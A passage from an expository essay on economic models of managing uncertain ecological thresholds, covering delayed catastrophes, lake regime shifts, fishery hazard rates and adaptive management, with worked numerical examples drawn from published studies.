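|---|---|---|---|
| exactly 0.6 | 0.60 | 0% | 0.60 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.50 | 0% | 0.50 |
| 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.40 | 0% | 0.40 |
| 0.3 to 0.9 | 0.45 | 25% | 0.34 |
| 0.2 to 1.0 | 0.50 | 37.5% | 0.31 |

At first, more uncertainty lowers the best level of use, because the planner can avoid all risk by staying below the range. Once the range is wide, avoiding all risk would mean giving up too much, and a small cut in use reduces the risk only slightly, so she accepts some risk and uses more. Better knowledge always makes her better off, as the last column shows, but narrowing the range from 0.2–1.0 to 0.4–0.8 would give her a reason to use less.

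Brozović and Schlenker (2007), in *Resilience, Uncertainty, and the Role of Economics in Ecosystem Management*, found this pattern in a more realistic model of a lake. Phosphorus from farms builds up in the water, and above some threshold the lake starts to recycle phosphorus already in it. The lake can recover if the phosphorus level drops again. The planner weighs the benefits of allowing more pollution against the harm. As her uncertainty about the threshold grows, the amount of pollution she allows may first fall and then rise. Random variation in natural phosphorus has a similar effect, because restraint achieves little when the weather largely determines whether the lake crosses the threshold.

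Other economists had found that more uncertainty always calls for more caution. Brozović and Schlenker attribute part of the disagreement to differences between the models. In Tsur and Zemel's work, more uncertainty means a higher risk of the event, but in a lake that can switch both ways it may not. Brozović and Schlenker also noticed the same rise and fall in the results of two earlier numerical studies. One had not reported it, and the other had treated it as a numerical artefact.

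The published version, *Optimal management of an ecosystem with an unknown threshold* (Brozovic and Schlenker, 2011), suggests that the pattern helps explain why regulators often give conflicting arguments about how much pollution to cut. Two regulators may agree on how a lake works and what is at stake, but still disagree because one is more certain about where the threshold lies. The model keeps the planner's beliefs about the threshold fixed, so it does not address whether she should take small steps in order to learn.

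### What makes small steps worthwhile

The one-step result depends on four assumptions. Crossing the threshold is equally bad however far past it the planner goes, she gets no warning that it is near, she can't go back, and she can move as far as she likes at once. If any of these changes, she may take several steps instead, though not always because that is safer.

If the damage grows with the overshoot, small steps limit it. Suppose that in the worked example crossing the threshold also creates a clean-up cost of k per unit of overshoot. A single step from 0.2 to 0.5 has a 37.5% chance of crossing, with an average overshoot of 0.15 if it does. Two steps of 0.15 have the same chance of crossing, but the average overshoot is only 0.075. Taking two steps lowers the expected clean-up cost by 0.028k and the planner's expected first-year payoff by 0.028. If her final target stays at 0.5, two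 steps are therefore better whenever k is above 1, that is, when cleaning up after an overshoot costs more than one year's payoff from the same amount of activity. This condition is fairly easy to meet, and easier still if she needs to pause for only a month between steps.

Diekert found that repeated steps are optimal only if what remains after a crossing falls steeply enough as the overshoot grows. In his example, a reservoir stops refilling once its users cross the threshold, and they must live on whatever is left. A single owner then approaches her final level in stages. Two users sharing the reservoir instead take one step that is too large, unless they are extremely patient, because neither counts the extra damage her overshoot does to the other.

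Economists have found the same contrast in other settings. Diekert cites a 1991 paper by Rafael Rob in which firms add capacity without knowing how large their market is. They expand gradually because building far too much costs them much more than building slightly too little. In a 2004 paper by Christopher Costello and Larry Karp, a regulator sets a pollution quota without knowing what it costs firms to cut pollution. She loses no more by setting the quota much too high than slightly too high, and she experiments only once.

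In *Watch Your Step* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2014), a policymaker watches how the climate responds in each period and updates her beliefs about where an irreversible tipping point lies. She treats temperatures the world has already reached without tipping as safe, so only untried temperatures carry risk. In the simulations, possible tipping points raise the optimal carbon tax by an amount that grows over time and lower the optimal peak temperature by up to 0.5°C. The welfare loss from tipping depends on how the policymaker responds afterwards, rather than being fixed. An earlier version, *Tipping points and ambiguity*, describes its advance as letting both this loss and the learning depend on the chosen path, which previous work had not done.

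Diekert gives two reasons why their policymaker learns over several periods. Overshooting by more does more damage, and an economy can't change its stock of factories and power stations overnight, so it can't take the whole step at once. A limit on speed produces a series of steps without making them useful for learning. In his square-root example, a single owner who may expand by no more than 0.1 a year goes from 0.2 to 0.3 and then to 0.39, instead of straight to 0.40. She ends up slightly more cautious, but she would have preferred to move faster. People often expand an activity gradually because they can't build, hire or sell faster, and that is not evidence that their pace protects anyone.

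A warning before the threshold changes the problem far more. Suppose the hillside above the reservoir always starts to creep when the water is within 0.05 of the threshold, and the engineers notice before raising the water again. The planner can go up from 0.2 by 0.05 a year and stop at the first movement. She never crosses the threshold and ends up at 0.575 on average. With a discount factor of 0.95, this is worth as much as a steady 0.50 a year, compared with 0.31 for the single step to 0.5. But the steps must be no longer than the zone in which the warning appears. With steps of 0.1, she would cross the threshold without warning about half the time. The warning also has to exist, and Brozović and Schlenker doubt that it does in systems like their lake, where monitoring on the safe side gives little or no information about how close the threshold is.

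Searching also makes sense if the planner can go back. Suppose that if she crosses the threshold, she loses only that year's payoff and can then return to the known-safe level. A failure is now also informative, because it shows that the threshold lies below the level she tried. With a discount factor of 0.95, a planner who treats each trial as her last should try about 0.6 first. If that fails, she should try about 0.4, and if it succeeds, about 0.8. Further trials are worthwhile as long as the threshold could be more than 5% above the known-safe level.

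Reversibility therefore makes repeated trials worthwhile, but not small ones. The first trial goes further than 0.5, which was best when crossing was final. The planner's caution depends on how much payoff she loses by restoring the system. If she lost as much as all future payoff at the known-safe level, her first trial would be 0.5 again.

Groeneveld, Springborn and Costello (2014), in *Repeated Experimentation to Learn About a Flow-Pollutant Threshold*, analysed this case for a pollutant that doesn't accumulate and whose damage people can reverse at some cost. They measured experimentation as the difference between the best level of activity with learning and the best level without it. More patient managers experimented more, but experimentation did not consistently rise or fall with the cost of restoration. This is probably because a manager would choose a high level anyway when restoration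 is very cheap, and won't take the risk even to learn when it is very expensive. In their computations, the best sequence of experiments sometimes crossed the same threshold several times before the manager stopped.

This makes sense only if she can tell when she has crossed the threshold. If the signs are noisy, she may turn back while she is still safe or carry on after crossing. Tankov (2025) modelled climate policy with a tipping point that is hard to detect, and found that the best policy alternates between strong and weak periods as the perceived likelihood of having crossed it rises and falls.

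## Thresholds whose effects appear late

In most of the models so far, a planner who moves up and sees nothing happen can treat the new level as safe. If the effect is delayed, as with the hillside that took two years to respond to rising water, she may already have crossed the threshold without knowing, so she can't be sure that any level she has tried is safe.

### How much a quiet record shows

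Suppose that a step has a 0.2 chance of having triggered a catastrophe, and that a triggered catastrophe takes two years on average to appear. Suppose also that the delay is exponential, which means that a hidden catastrophe is as likely to appear next month as it was in the first month. The chance that it stays hidden for t years is e^(−t/2). By Bayes' rule, the chance that a catastrophe is on its way after t quiet years is

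0.2 × e^(−t/2) / (0.2 × e^(−t/2) + 0.8)

| Quiet years | Chance that a triggered catastrophe would still be hidden | Chance that one is on its way |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.2 |
| 2 | 37% | 0.084 |
| 4 | 14% | 0.033 |
| 6 | 5% | 0.012 |

If the effect were immediate, the last column would fall to zero on the first day.

Waiting two years gives the planner evidence about which case she is in, but it doesn't make the bad case any less likely. The probability drops from 0.2 to 0.084 only if no catastrophe strikes in that time. There is also a 12.6% chance that one does, which raises the probability to 1. As with the dam survey, the possible results average out to the prior.

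The calculation also assumes that she knows the average delay. If the average is equally likely to be two years or twenty, the chance after six quiet years is 0.09, about seven times the figure in the table. The distribution of the delay matters too, because an exponential distribution makes an early appearance more likely than a late one. If the catastrophe never takes less than five years to appear, four quiet years are no evidence of safety.

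### The legacy of past steps

*Catastrophes, delays, and learning* (Liski and Salanié, 2026) presents a general model of this problem. A planner controls a stock that she can raise or lower, such as the greenhouse gas in the air or the number of people infected in a pandemic. The first time the stock exceeds an unknown threshold, it triggers a catastrophe, which occurs after an exponentially distributed delay. The planner can see the catastrophe but not the trigger. For example, the Greenland ice sheet may have passed the point of drastic melting in the 1970s, or may not reach it for years, and nobody can yet tell which.

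They measure the danger left by past steps with what they call the legacy of the past. This is the probability that those steps have already triggered the catastrophe, given that it hasn't occurred yet. To calculate it, take each past step, multiply the prior chance that the threshold lay within it by the chance that the effect would still be hidden, and add up the results. Call the sum H. If m is the highest level ever tried and L(m) is the prior probability that the threshold lies above it, then

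legacy = H / (H + L(m))

The table above is the case of a single step, with L(m) = 0.8.

The legacy depends on when the steps took place as well as how far they went. If two countries each had their own atmosphere with the same stock of greenhouse gas, the one that built up its stock in the last ten years would have a larger legacy than the one that did so a century ago. The planner therefore needs to know the dates of past steps in addition to the current level and the highest level tried, which were enough in the immediate-threshold models.

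While she holds still, the legacy π falls at the rate λπ(1 − π), where λ is 1 divided by the average delay. This is the equation for the fading fear of a disaster in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, but there nothing that people did could affect whether a disaster was coming. Here, each new step adds to the danger. If r is the chance per year that expansion crosses the threshold, given that it hasn't already, Liski and Salanié's equations imply

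dπ/dt = (1 − π)(r − λπ)

If r stays constant and is smaller than λ, the legacy settles at r/λ, the yearly risk multiplied by the average delay. With a 5% yearly risk and an average delay of two years, the legacy is still 10% after thirty quiet years. With an average delay of twenty years, it is 50% after twenty quiet years of expansion. A longer quiet record is no more reassuring if the planner keeps expanding, because the most recent steps have not had time to show their effects.

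Liski and Salanié use the legacy to relate two older kinds of model. In models of immediate thresholds, past steps are certainly harmless if nothing has happened, so the legacy is 0. In many hazard-rate models, the catastrophe is certain to come eventually, which amounts to a legacy of 1. Real planners usually face a legacy between 0 and 1.

### What a pause achieves

In this model, the planner can't cancel or delay a catastrophe once it has been triggered, but she may be able to limit the damage by lowering the stock before it strikes. In many hazard-rate models, by contrast, lowering the stock also postpones the catastrophe. Liski and Salanié compare the planner to a skater on ice that gets thinner away from the shore. The ice will break some time after the first crack, but a skater who has turned back by then will be closer to land.

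Suppose that she is considering one more small step, which she won't reverse. Its expected cost is

(1 − π) × (chance that it triggers a catastrophe × damage) + π × (extra damage if a catastrophe is already coming)

The first part shrinks as π grows because she can't trigger the same catastrophe twice. The second part grows because a catastrophe that has already been triggered will now occur at a higher stock.

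In this example, the step has a 1% chance of triggering a catastrophe that costs 100 in present value, so the first bracket is 1. The extra damage is 0.2 if a lower stock would hardly help, or 3 if it would help a great deal. The table shows the cost of the step by the number of quiet years since the earlier step.

| Quiet years | Legacy | Cost if extra damage is 0.2 | Cost if extra damage is 3 |
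|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.84 | 1.40 |
| 2 | 0.084 | 0.93 | 1.17 |
| 4 | 0.033 | 0.97 | 1.07 |
| 6 | 0.012 | 0.99 | 1.02 |

When the extra damage is 0.2, a step with a gain of 0.9 is worth taking at once but not after two years without a catastrophe, because those years make the decision-maker more confident that there is still something to lose. A pause gives her nothing useful. Good news is a reason not to take the step, and the only possible bad news is the catastrophe itself, which comes too late to act on.

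When the extra damage is 3, a step with a gain of 1.1 isn't worth taking until a little over three quiet years have passed. In this case the pause does protect her, because it keeps the stock low in the years when a triggered catastrophe is most likely to occur.

The delay also favours going further because the model discounts later harm. With a 5% discount rate, an average delay of two years reduces the weight of the damage to 91%, and an average delay of twenty years reduces it to 50%. Whether it is right to discount a catastrophe in this way is a separate question.

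### Fatalism, or stopping and starting again

Whether a heavy legacy calls for more or less caution depends on two levels of the stock, Q_E and Q_D. Q_E is the level at which the planner would stop experimenting if she knew no past step had triggered a catastrophe. Q_D is the level she would aim for if she knew a catastrophe was on its way.

If Q_E is lower than Q_D, limiting the damage achieves little. Liski and Salanié prove that a planner who starts below both levels should never lower the stock, and should stop raising it permanently at a level between the two. The larger the legacy when she stops, the higher that level is. They call this fatalism, because a planner who probably faces a catastrophe and can't reduce its damage has little reason to give up the benefits before it arrives.

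One of their examples is a carbon budget, a limit on total emissions. The safe limit is unknown, and each ton emitted brings the same benefit. When limiting the damage achieves little, the planner should emit as fast as possible and then stop. The heavier the initial legacy, the more she should emit in total. Above a critical legacy, she should never stop, which makes the catastrophe certain.

In their pandemic simulation, the catastrophe is a breakdown of the health system or the economy. The planner prioritizes economic activity, and the infection level starts at 32, with Q_E at 50 and Q_D at 110. A heavier initial legacy again leads to a higher final level. Because infections rise quickly, the legacy also grows along the way, so the planner's speed is part of her reason for going further. This reasoning is valid within the model but dangerous to apply on weak evidence, because an official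 who wrongly believed that the catastrophe was already on its way could cause it by acting on that belief.

If Q_D is lower than Q_E, limiting the damage is worth a lot, and a heavy legacy makes the planner more cautious. She first cuts the stock so that a catastrophe would do less damage. As years pass without a catastrophe, the legacy falls and she raises the stock again. A heavier legacy calls for a longer or deeper cut, but the level she settles at doesn't depend on it. The proof covers plans that don't make the catastrophe certain.

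In the carbon example, a planner who has already gone past Q_E should hold the stock where it is if the legacy is small. Otherwise, she should reduce it as fast as possible until a first date, raise it as fast as possible until a second date, and then keep it at its old peak. Both dates are later if the legacy is larger. In the pandemic version, which starts at an infection level of 230, any legacy above zero justifies a complete lockdown at first. The planner then relaxes the lockdown gradually, and infections return to 230.

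A planner who returns to her old peak adds no risk of crossing the threshold, because she has already reached that level. But if the old peak was below Q_E, she should eventually go past it, resuming experimentation after a pause. *Tipping points, delays, and the control of catastrophes* (Salanié and Liski, 2019), an early version of the work, described the best policy as quick experiments followed by cautious periods of watching. In Diekert's model, by contrast, crossing the threshold has immediate effects, and a planner who has stopped experimenting never has a reason to start again.

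Liski and Salanié suggest that different beliefs about the legacy could explain why similar countries responded differently to Covid-19. Sweden's state epidemiologist, Anders Tegnell, argued that nobody could really contain the virus and that strict lockdowns would only postpone the inevitable, which resembles a belief in a heavy legacy. Finland and Norway adopted strict early measures, which Liski and Salanié attribute to a belief in a light one. The comparison illustrates their model but does not test it, and the fit is loose. In the model, a planner cuts infections only when she thinks the legacy is heavy and that cutting will limit the damage. If she thinks the legacy is light, she holds infections steady at a low level or lets them rise.

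Guillouet and Martimort's *Acting in the Darkness* (2024) finds a similar fatalism in a model where crossing an unseen tipping point raises the hazard rate of a catastrophe that ends all benefits. A decision-maker who thinks she has probably passed the point acts almost as if only today's benefits mattered. When successive decision-makers can't observe whether their predecessors departed from the expected path, each acts more cautiously than the best plan requires. Their *Institutional Design for Environmental Acts* (2026) finds that limits on early actions can improve welfare when later officials see the current stock but hold biased beliefs about the danger. In both papers, knowing the present level is not enough to make a good decision.

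### Stress that is still building

A late effect doesn't always mean that the catastrophe is already unavoidable. *Inertia Risk* (Crépin and Nævdal, 2020) models a delay between a physical quantity, such as temperature, and the hazard rate that results from it. In its climate example, higher temperatures build up stress in the environment, and that stress can trigger a catastrophe even after the temperature has stopped rising (Stockholm Resilience Centre, *Adding realism to risks*, 2019).

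Suppose the temperature rises by one unit. Stress starts at zero and each year closes a tenth of the gap between it and the temperature rise, so it reaches 0.41 after five years. A catastrophe occurs if stress passes a limit that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2. If the planner holds the temperature steady after the first rise, the chance of an eventual catastrophe is still 50%. After five years without one, she knows that the limit is above 0.41, and the remaining chance is 37%. If she then lowers the temperature to 0.41 units above its starting level, stress stops rising and the risk disappears.

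In Liski and Salanié's model, the planner can never remove the risk from past steps in this way. The difference is in what she is uncertain about. Under inertia, she knows that the present level of stress hasn't caused a catastrophe, but the further stress that her past decisions have set in motion could. She may have time to prevent it, but she has to go back some of the way rather than just stop.

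Crépin and Nævdal find that with inertia, the chance that a catastrophe will ever happen can be anywhere between zero and one, whereas in standard models it is typically either zero or one. In the working-paper version, *Inertia in risk; improving economic models of catastrophes* (2017), they warn that models without inertia could produce seriously flawed policy advice. They acknowledge that their approach is less suited to complicated systems in which many interacting factors affect the risk.

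### Spacing and size

When effects appear late, the size of the steps and the time between them matter in different ways. Suppose a planner is considering a move with a 0.2 chance of triggering a catastrophe, which would strike after an average delay of two years. If she splits the move into two halves, each covering half of that chance, the total chance of crossing the threshold is still 0.2, as with immediate effects. Splitting helps only if a catastrophe triggered by the first half strikes before she takes the second, and if having gone only halfway reduces the damage.

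If the halves are three months apart, only about 12% of the catastrophes triggered by the first half will have appeared before the second. Waiting until the legacy has fallen to 1%, which takes 4.8 years, raises this to about 91%. So small steps in quick succession are nearly the same as one large step.

Smaller steps don't shorten the wait after each step by much. After the full move, the chance that harm is already on its way takes 6.4 years to fall to 1%, compared with 4.8 years after the first half of the move. The second half needs another 5.2 years, so moving in two halves takes ten years in total. The wait depends mainly on the average delay before harm appears. Cutting the odds to a tenth of their starting value takes 2.3 times that delay, whatever the size of the step. That is 4.6 years if the average delay is two years, and 46 years if it is twenty.

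Waiting ten years between the two halves of a deployment is worthwhile only if it limits the damage enough to make up for the lost benefits. If the catastrophe would be just as bad at any level of deployment, waiting postpones the second half's risk along with its benefits and makes neither half safer. If stress is still building, waiting can give the planner time to see that she needs to return to a lower level, provided that some sign of the stress appears before the catastrophe.

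A similar pattern appears in research races. *Racing with a rearview mirror* (Klein, Marlats and Ménager, 2026) found that investors whose projects show results only after a lag alternate between investing and taking breaks, and that the breaks disappear when the lag is short enough.

A planner can often choose the size of a step from what she knows about the activity, but to choose the interval between steps she needs an estimate of how long harm takes to appear. The absence of harm so far gives her little help, since a step with delayed effects looks the same as a harmless one until the catastrophe occurs. She would need evidence from other cases, such as how long similar hillsides took to fail after their reservoirs were filled.

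## Managing systems that can shift to a worse state

In the models of delayed harm, a catastrophe happens once and the planner counts the loss. Many natural systems, however, continue in a worse state after crossing a threshold, and people still have to manage them. This lasting change in how a system behaves is called a regime shift. Lakes are the best-studied cases because there are many of them and ecologists have seen similar shifts in one after another.

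### How a clear lake turns turbid

Farms and sewage works send phosphorus into a lake, where it feeds algae. At low concentrations the water stays clear, plants root on the bottom and hold the mud in place, and most of the phosphorus sinks into the mud or flows out. At higher concentrations, algae cloud the water and shade out the plants. Wind then stirs up the bare mud, and rotting algae use up the oxygen near the bottom. The loss of oxygen makes the mud release phosphorus it had stored, which feeds more algae.

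A common simplified model has one equation. Let x be the phosphorus in the water, a the load that arrives each year, and b the yearly rate at which the lake loses phosphorus to the mud and the outflow. Then

dx/dt = a − bx + x²/(1 + x²)

The last term is the recycling from the mud, which is tiny when x is small, then rises steeply and levels off at 1, the most the mud can release in a year.

Suppose b is 0.52. As the load rises slowly from zero to 0.074, phosphorus rises smoothly to 0.31. At any higher load, recycling grows faster than losses, and phosphorus climbs to about 1.4 before it settles. Cutting the load back to 0.074 doesn't clear the water, because the mud now supplies most of the phosphorus. The town has to cut the load below 0.020, about a quarter of the level that caused the shift. This is hysteresis in the ecologists' sense. (Tsur and Zemel's aquifer users also ended in different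 places depending on where they started, but there the cause was the planner's caution, and here it is the lake.)

How much hysteresis there is depends on how fast the lake loses phosphorus.

| Loss rate b | Load at which the lake turns turbid | Load at which it clears again |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | no sudden change | no sudden change |
| 0.60 | 0.102 | 0.090 |
| 0.52 | 0.074 | 0.020 |
| 0.45 | 0.054 | stays turbid even with no load |

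Carpenter, Brock and Hanson (1999), in *Ecological and Social Dynamics in Simple Models of Ecosystem Management*, distinguish hysteretic lakes, which recover only after extremely low phosphorus inputs for an extended period, from irreversible ones, which don't recover through lower inputs alone. A manager who plans to raise the phosphorus load in steps and step back if the water clouds is relying on the lake to clear once the load returns to its earlier level. But a load that is safe for a clear lake can be far too high for a turbid one to recover, so a known-safe level can stop being safe once the lake has shifted.

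The shift can also be slow enough to miss. Suppose phosphorus in the third row's lake has settled at 0.30, just short of the threshold, and the town raises the load by 9%, to 0.08. Phosphorus takes about 14 years to reach 0.4 and 33 years to reach 1.0. After 14 years, returning to the old load is no longer enough to make phosphorus fall, and the town has to cut the load below 0.070. After 25 years, the load has to be below 0.047.

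Recovery is slow for the same reason. If the town stopped all phosphorus after the lake had settled at 1.4, the level in the model would take about 32 years to fall to 0.4, and more than half of that time would pass while it fell from 1.2 to 0.8. The UW–Madison Center for Limnology (2024) reported a modelling study of Lake Mendota in Wisconsin with a similar message. Paul Hanson, who led the study, advised people to keep up conservation efforts that seem to achieve nothing, because a period without visible change can mean that a lake is shifting into a new state.

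### Putting the danger into a hazard rate

Weather can also tip a lake into a worse state at a load it has tolerated for years, as when a wet spring washes manure off the fields. Economists often represent this with a hazard rate that depends on a stock, such as the phosphorus in a lake or the fish in a bay, so even holding the stock constant carries some risk.

Maureen Cropper's *Regulating activities with catastrophic environmental effects* (1976) began this line of work in environmental economics. *Optimal Management with Potential Regime Shifts* (Polasky, de Zeeuw and Wagener, 2010) describes her model as one in which people lose all their utility once they cross an unknown threshold, and the chance of crossing it rises with pollution.

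William Reed found a way to turn problems with a randomly timed shift into ones without randomness. If λ is the hazard rate, the chance that the shift has not happened by time t is e raised to the power of minus the total hazard up to t. The planner multiplies each year's payoff by that chance, then adds the chance that the shift comes in that year times the value of what remains afterwards. This gives a single sum in which the discount rate r becomes r + λ. Harry Clarke and Reed (1994) applied the method to a society that chooses between consumption and pollution when pollution raises the chance of a permanent collapse. They found that the threat of collapse could lead the society to pollute either more or less.

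### Four cases for a fishery

Polasky and colleagues explained that ambiguity by separating two questions, whether the manager can influence the hazard and what the shift does.

Their manager holds a fish stock at s. It grows by G(s) a year, and she sells the growth at a price p. Until a shift, the fishery is worth V₁(s), and afterwards it is worth V₂(s). Suppose she considers leaving one more fish in the water, which costs her p in sales today. At the best stock, the interest she gives up on that money equals what the fish brings her each year:

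rp = pG′(s) − λ(s)[p − V₂′(s)] − λ′(s)[V₁(s) − V₂(s)]

The first term on the right is the extra growth from one more fish. The next is the expected fall in the value of the fish itself, since after a shift it is worth V₂′(s) instead of p. The last is the gain from a lower hazard. More fish make a shift less likely, so λ′ is negative and this term adds to the return. Dividing by p and rearranging gives

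G′(s) = r + λ(s)[1 − V₂′(s)/p] + λ′(s)[V₁(s) − V₂(s)]/p

Polasky and colleagues derive this result in slightly different notation. Growth per extra fish falls as the stock rises, so a larger right side means a smaller optimal stock and heavier fishing. With no threat, the rule is G′(s) = r.

If the shift wipes out the fish and the hazard rate λ is constant, V₂ and λ′ are both zero. The rule becomes G′(s) = r + λ, and the manager fishes harder than if there were no threat.

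If the shift wipes out the fish but a larger stock lowers the hazard, the optimal stock s satisfies G′(s) = r + λ + λ′V₁/p, where G is the stock's natural growth, r is the discount rate, λ is the hazard rate, V₁ is the value of the fishery before the shift and p is the price of fish. The λ term favours heavier fishing and the last term, which is negative, favours lighter fishing, so the net effect is ambiguous. Clarke and Reed studied this case.

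If the shift only makes the fish grow more slowly, no fish die when it happens. The manager then has more fish than she wants and sells the surplus at once, so an extra fish is still worth p and V₂′ equals p. With a fixed hazard, the hazard terms cancel, leaving only r. She therefore fishes as she would without the threat and adjusts if the shift comes.

If the shift slows growth and a larger stock lowers the hazard, only the last term is added to r. That term is negative, so she always keeps a larger stock. This is the only one of the four cases in which the threat always leads to more caution.

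The table shows the cases for a bay with a maximum stock of 1, growth of s(1 − s) and a discount rate of 5%. Without a threat, the best stock is 0.475. The fixed hazard is 5% a year, and the variable one is 10% times the missing share of the stock, which is also about 5% when the bay is half full.

| What the shift does | Best stock if the hazard is fixed | Best stock if more fish lower it |
|---|---|---|
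| Wipes out the fish | 0.45 (less caution) | 0.59 (more caution here, ambiguous in general) |
| Cuts the stock the bay can hold to 0.75 | 0.475 (no change) | 0.50 (more caution) |

The ambiguous case favours caution more easily than its name suggests. At a hazard of 5%, the threat justifies a larger stock if raising the stock by 0.1 lowers the hazard by more than about 0.2 percentage points. At a hazard of 50%, the same rise would have to lower it by about 11 points. When collapse is nearly certain, small improvements in the odds don't make waiting worthwhile.

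### Why certain doom acts like a discount rate

With a fixed hazard, the collapse will come eventually whatever anyone does. The manager values next decade's fish less because she may never get to catch them, so she plans as if she had become more impatient. With a 5% discount rate, a payoff in 20 years is worth 37% as much as the same payoff today. Adding a 5% hazard lowers that to 14%. Polasky and colleagues compare this to a person who saves less because their risk of dying has gone up. Reed found the same effect in forests, where a landowner facing a risk of fire cuts the timber sooner.

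This is a simpler form of the fatalism of Liski and Salanié's planner. Suppose a collapse carries an extra loss of fixed size. If the hazard is also fixed, the manager can't alter the chance of suffering that loss, so making it ten times worse doesn't change what she does. Oddly, she behaves the same whether the threat is to a fishing business or to a whole coast. The loss starts to matter once her choices affect the hazard.

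*The management of fragile resources* (Tsur and Zemel, 2015) shows that a hazard's two effects, impatience and the wish to reduce the hazard, carry over to a much wider class of problems with a single stock. Which effect is stronger depends on λ′/(r + λ), the ratio of the hazard's responsiveness to the total discount rate.

### Pollution that does more harm after the shift

*Regime Shifts and Uncertainty in Pollution Control*, by De Zeeuw and Zemel, examines the same question for a pollutant that builds up. In its model, benefits level off as emissions rise, and damage grows with the square of the stock. At a random moment, the damage done by any given stock jumps permanently to a higher level. The paper compares this jump with a "doomsday" event, after which all economic activity stops and both benefits and damage are zero.

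The table applies their formulas to an example in which the discount rate is 5%, 5% of the pollutant decays each year, and damage per unit quadruples after the shift.

| Situation | Long-run pollution stock |
|---|---|
| No shift is possible | 10 |
| The shift has already happened | 4 |
| A shift may come, at a fixed hazard of 5% a year | 7.6 |
| Doomsday may come, at a fixed hazard of 5% a year | 12 |

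The prospect of a jump in damage always lowers pollution, even when nobody can influence the hazard, because the pollution will still be there after the shift and will then do four times the harm. The fishery manager had no reason to prepare because she could sell her surplus fish at once, but nobody can remove surplus carbon dioxide that quickly.

The threat of doomsday raises pollution instead, because a society that expects to stop existing doesn't worry about the pollution it leaves. De Zeeuw and Zemel show that as the jump in damage grows without limit, the best pollution stock falls to zero, while under doomsday it stays above the level that would be right with no threat. Setting the value after a catastrophe to zero makes the calculation easier, but it can greatly change the answer. That assumption is reasonable for a fishing business, but hard to defend for a society that counts the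 harm done to people who would have lived later.

The case for cutting pollution is stronger when pollution raises the hazard. The best level of pollution before the shift can even be lower than the best level after it, because after the shift there is no hazard left to reduce. In the example, with a stock of 4 and a hazard of 5%, this is true only if one more unit of pollution raises the hazard by more than 5 percentage points.

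If a society knows exactly which pollution stock triggers the jump, it should usually stop there. But in the example, if the trigger lies below about 2.1, crossing it is better, because holding pollution that low forever is worse than living with the higher damage. Either way, emissions should be lower from the start than if there were no trigger.

De Zeeuw and Zemel also let the society spend money before a shift to reduce the damage it would cause, as the Netherlands might by raising its dikes. Having this option increases emissions even before anything is built, because the society has less to fear from a shift.

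The results for fisheries are less firm than those for pollution, because Polasky and colleagues assume that each extra fish sold is worth the same. In *Managing renewable resources facing the risk of regime shifts*, de Zeeuw and He (2015) find that when people care about a steady income, a threat to growth can lead to either heavier or lighter fishing. Fishing can become heavier because a manager who sells off surplus fish after a shift has plenty of income then, so one more fish is worth less to her. If the hazard responds strongly enough to the stock, the threat always leads to lighter fishing.

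Competition makes the ambiguous case worse. *Stochastic growth and regime shift risk in renewable resource management* (Nkuiya and Diekert, 2023) reports Sakamoto's finding that users who don't cooperate take what they can when a collapse looks hard to avoid and become more careful when it looks avoidable.

### Learning by managing

Polasky and colleagues point out that the manager in their model never learns. She knows the hazard rate at the start and applies it until the shift. Many ecologists instead recommend adaptive management, which means treating each policy as an experiment and updating beliefs based on the results. American agencies have tried it in the Everglades and the Grand Canyon.

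Adaptive management can be passive or active. A passive manager makes the choice that looks best given her current beliefs, observes the result, updates those beliefs, and chooses again. An active manager also considers what she will learn from each choice, so she may make one that looks slightly worse to learn more.

Garry Peterson, Stephen Carpenter and William Brock tested passive adaptive management in a 2003 paper subtitled *An apparently rational route to collapse*. The managers in the paper monitor a lake, update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and choose the phosphorus load that maximises long-run net benefits. They are unsure only which of two models is true, one in which the mud never recycles phosphorus or one in which it always does. Boettiger (2012), in *robust control uncertainty reading notes*, describes the result as the collapse of an apparently optimally managed system. According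 to Polasky and colleagues, the lake typically collapses and recovers periodically.

The real lake recycles phosphorus only above a threshold, but neither model includes a threshold. A follow-up study, *Using Numerical Dynamic Programming to Compare Passive and Active Learning* (Bond and Loomis, 2008), gives numbers that show how this can mislead a manager. Recycling adds 0.2 to the phosphorus level, and random variation has a standard deviation of 0.14. While the lake is clear, an average year multiplies the odds in favour of "never recycles" by about 2.7. A manager who starts from even odds would be about 99% sure of "never recycles" after five such years, even though the lake would recycle phosphorus above the threshold.

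Suppose the threshold is 0.7. A manager who knew this would aim for a phosphorus level of 0.51, and random variation would carry the lake over the threshold in about 9% of years. A manager who is convinced that the lake never recycles phosphorus would aim for 0.68, which raises the yearly chance of crossing to about 45%. After a collapse, her data support the view that the lake always recycles, so she cuts the phosphorus load. When the lake clears, she starts to believe again that it never recycles.

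She updates correctly, but both answers she considers are wrong. More data don't help, because years without a shift look the same whether there is no threshold or it lies just beyond the levels she has tried.

Bond and Loomis also made their manager uncertain about the threshold, which she knows is at either 0.2 or 0.7. They compared passive with active management over 1,000 simulated centuries for each position. The active manager did better in 89% of runs when the threshold was at 0.7 but in only 45% when it was at 0.2, probably because experiments with higher loads do more harm when the threshold is low. The average gains were small and not statistically significant. In two sample runs, the manager's beliefs settled on the truth after 19 and 31 periods.

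Active management didn't always mean taking more risk. When the manager gave the low threshold a 50% probability, she experimented by allowing more phosphorus when the level was intermediate and less when it was very low or very high. When she gave it a probability of 40% or less, she didn't experiment at all. However, Rogers (2013), in *Managing ecological systems with unknown threshold locations*, found that across several kinds of ecosystem, a manager who counted the value of information generally took a greater risk of crossing the threshold.

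Bond and Loomis's lake also recovers quickly. It loses 90% of its phosphorus each year, so a manager who crosses the threshold can undo it by cutting the load the following year. In Diekert's model, where crossing was permanent and came without warning, experimenting to learn had no benefit. Most lakes fall between these two cases.

Lindkvist and Norberg (2014), in *Modeling experiential learning*, simulated a manager of a renewable resource using a learning algorithm that started with no knowledge of the resource and learned only by harvesting and seeing how the stock responded. When the stock grew back smoothly, the simulated manager achieved 90% of what a manager with perfect knowledge would have achieved. When the resource had a threshold, the figure fell to 65%, because experiments sometimes caused the resource to collapse. Experimenting moderately, valuing future stocks highly and adjusting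 to new evidence at a modest pace were likely to help.

Whether 65% is good depends on the alternative, which is 0% for a manager who knows nothing and isn't allowed to harvest. But the figure describes a simulated resource, and a person who needed the fish would care more about how bad the collapses were than about the average.

Some evidence supports experimenting. The environmental news service edie reported on a lake management simulation in which players who experimented limited how often and how severely the lake collapsed. Unlike Peterson's managers, these players weren't choosing between two wrong models.

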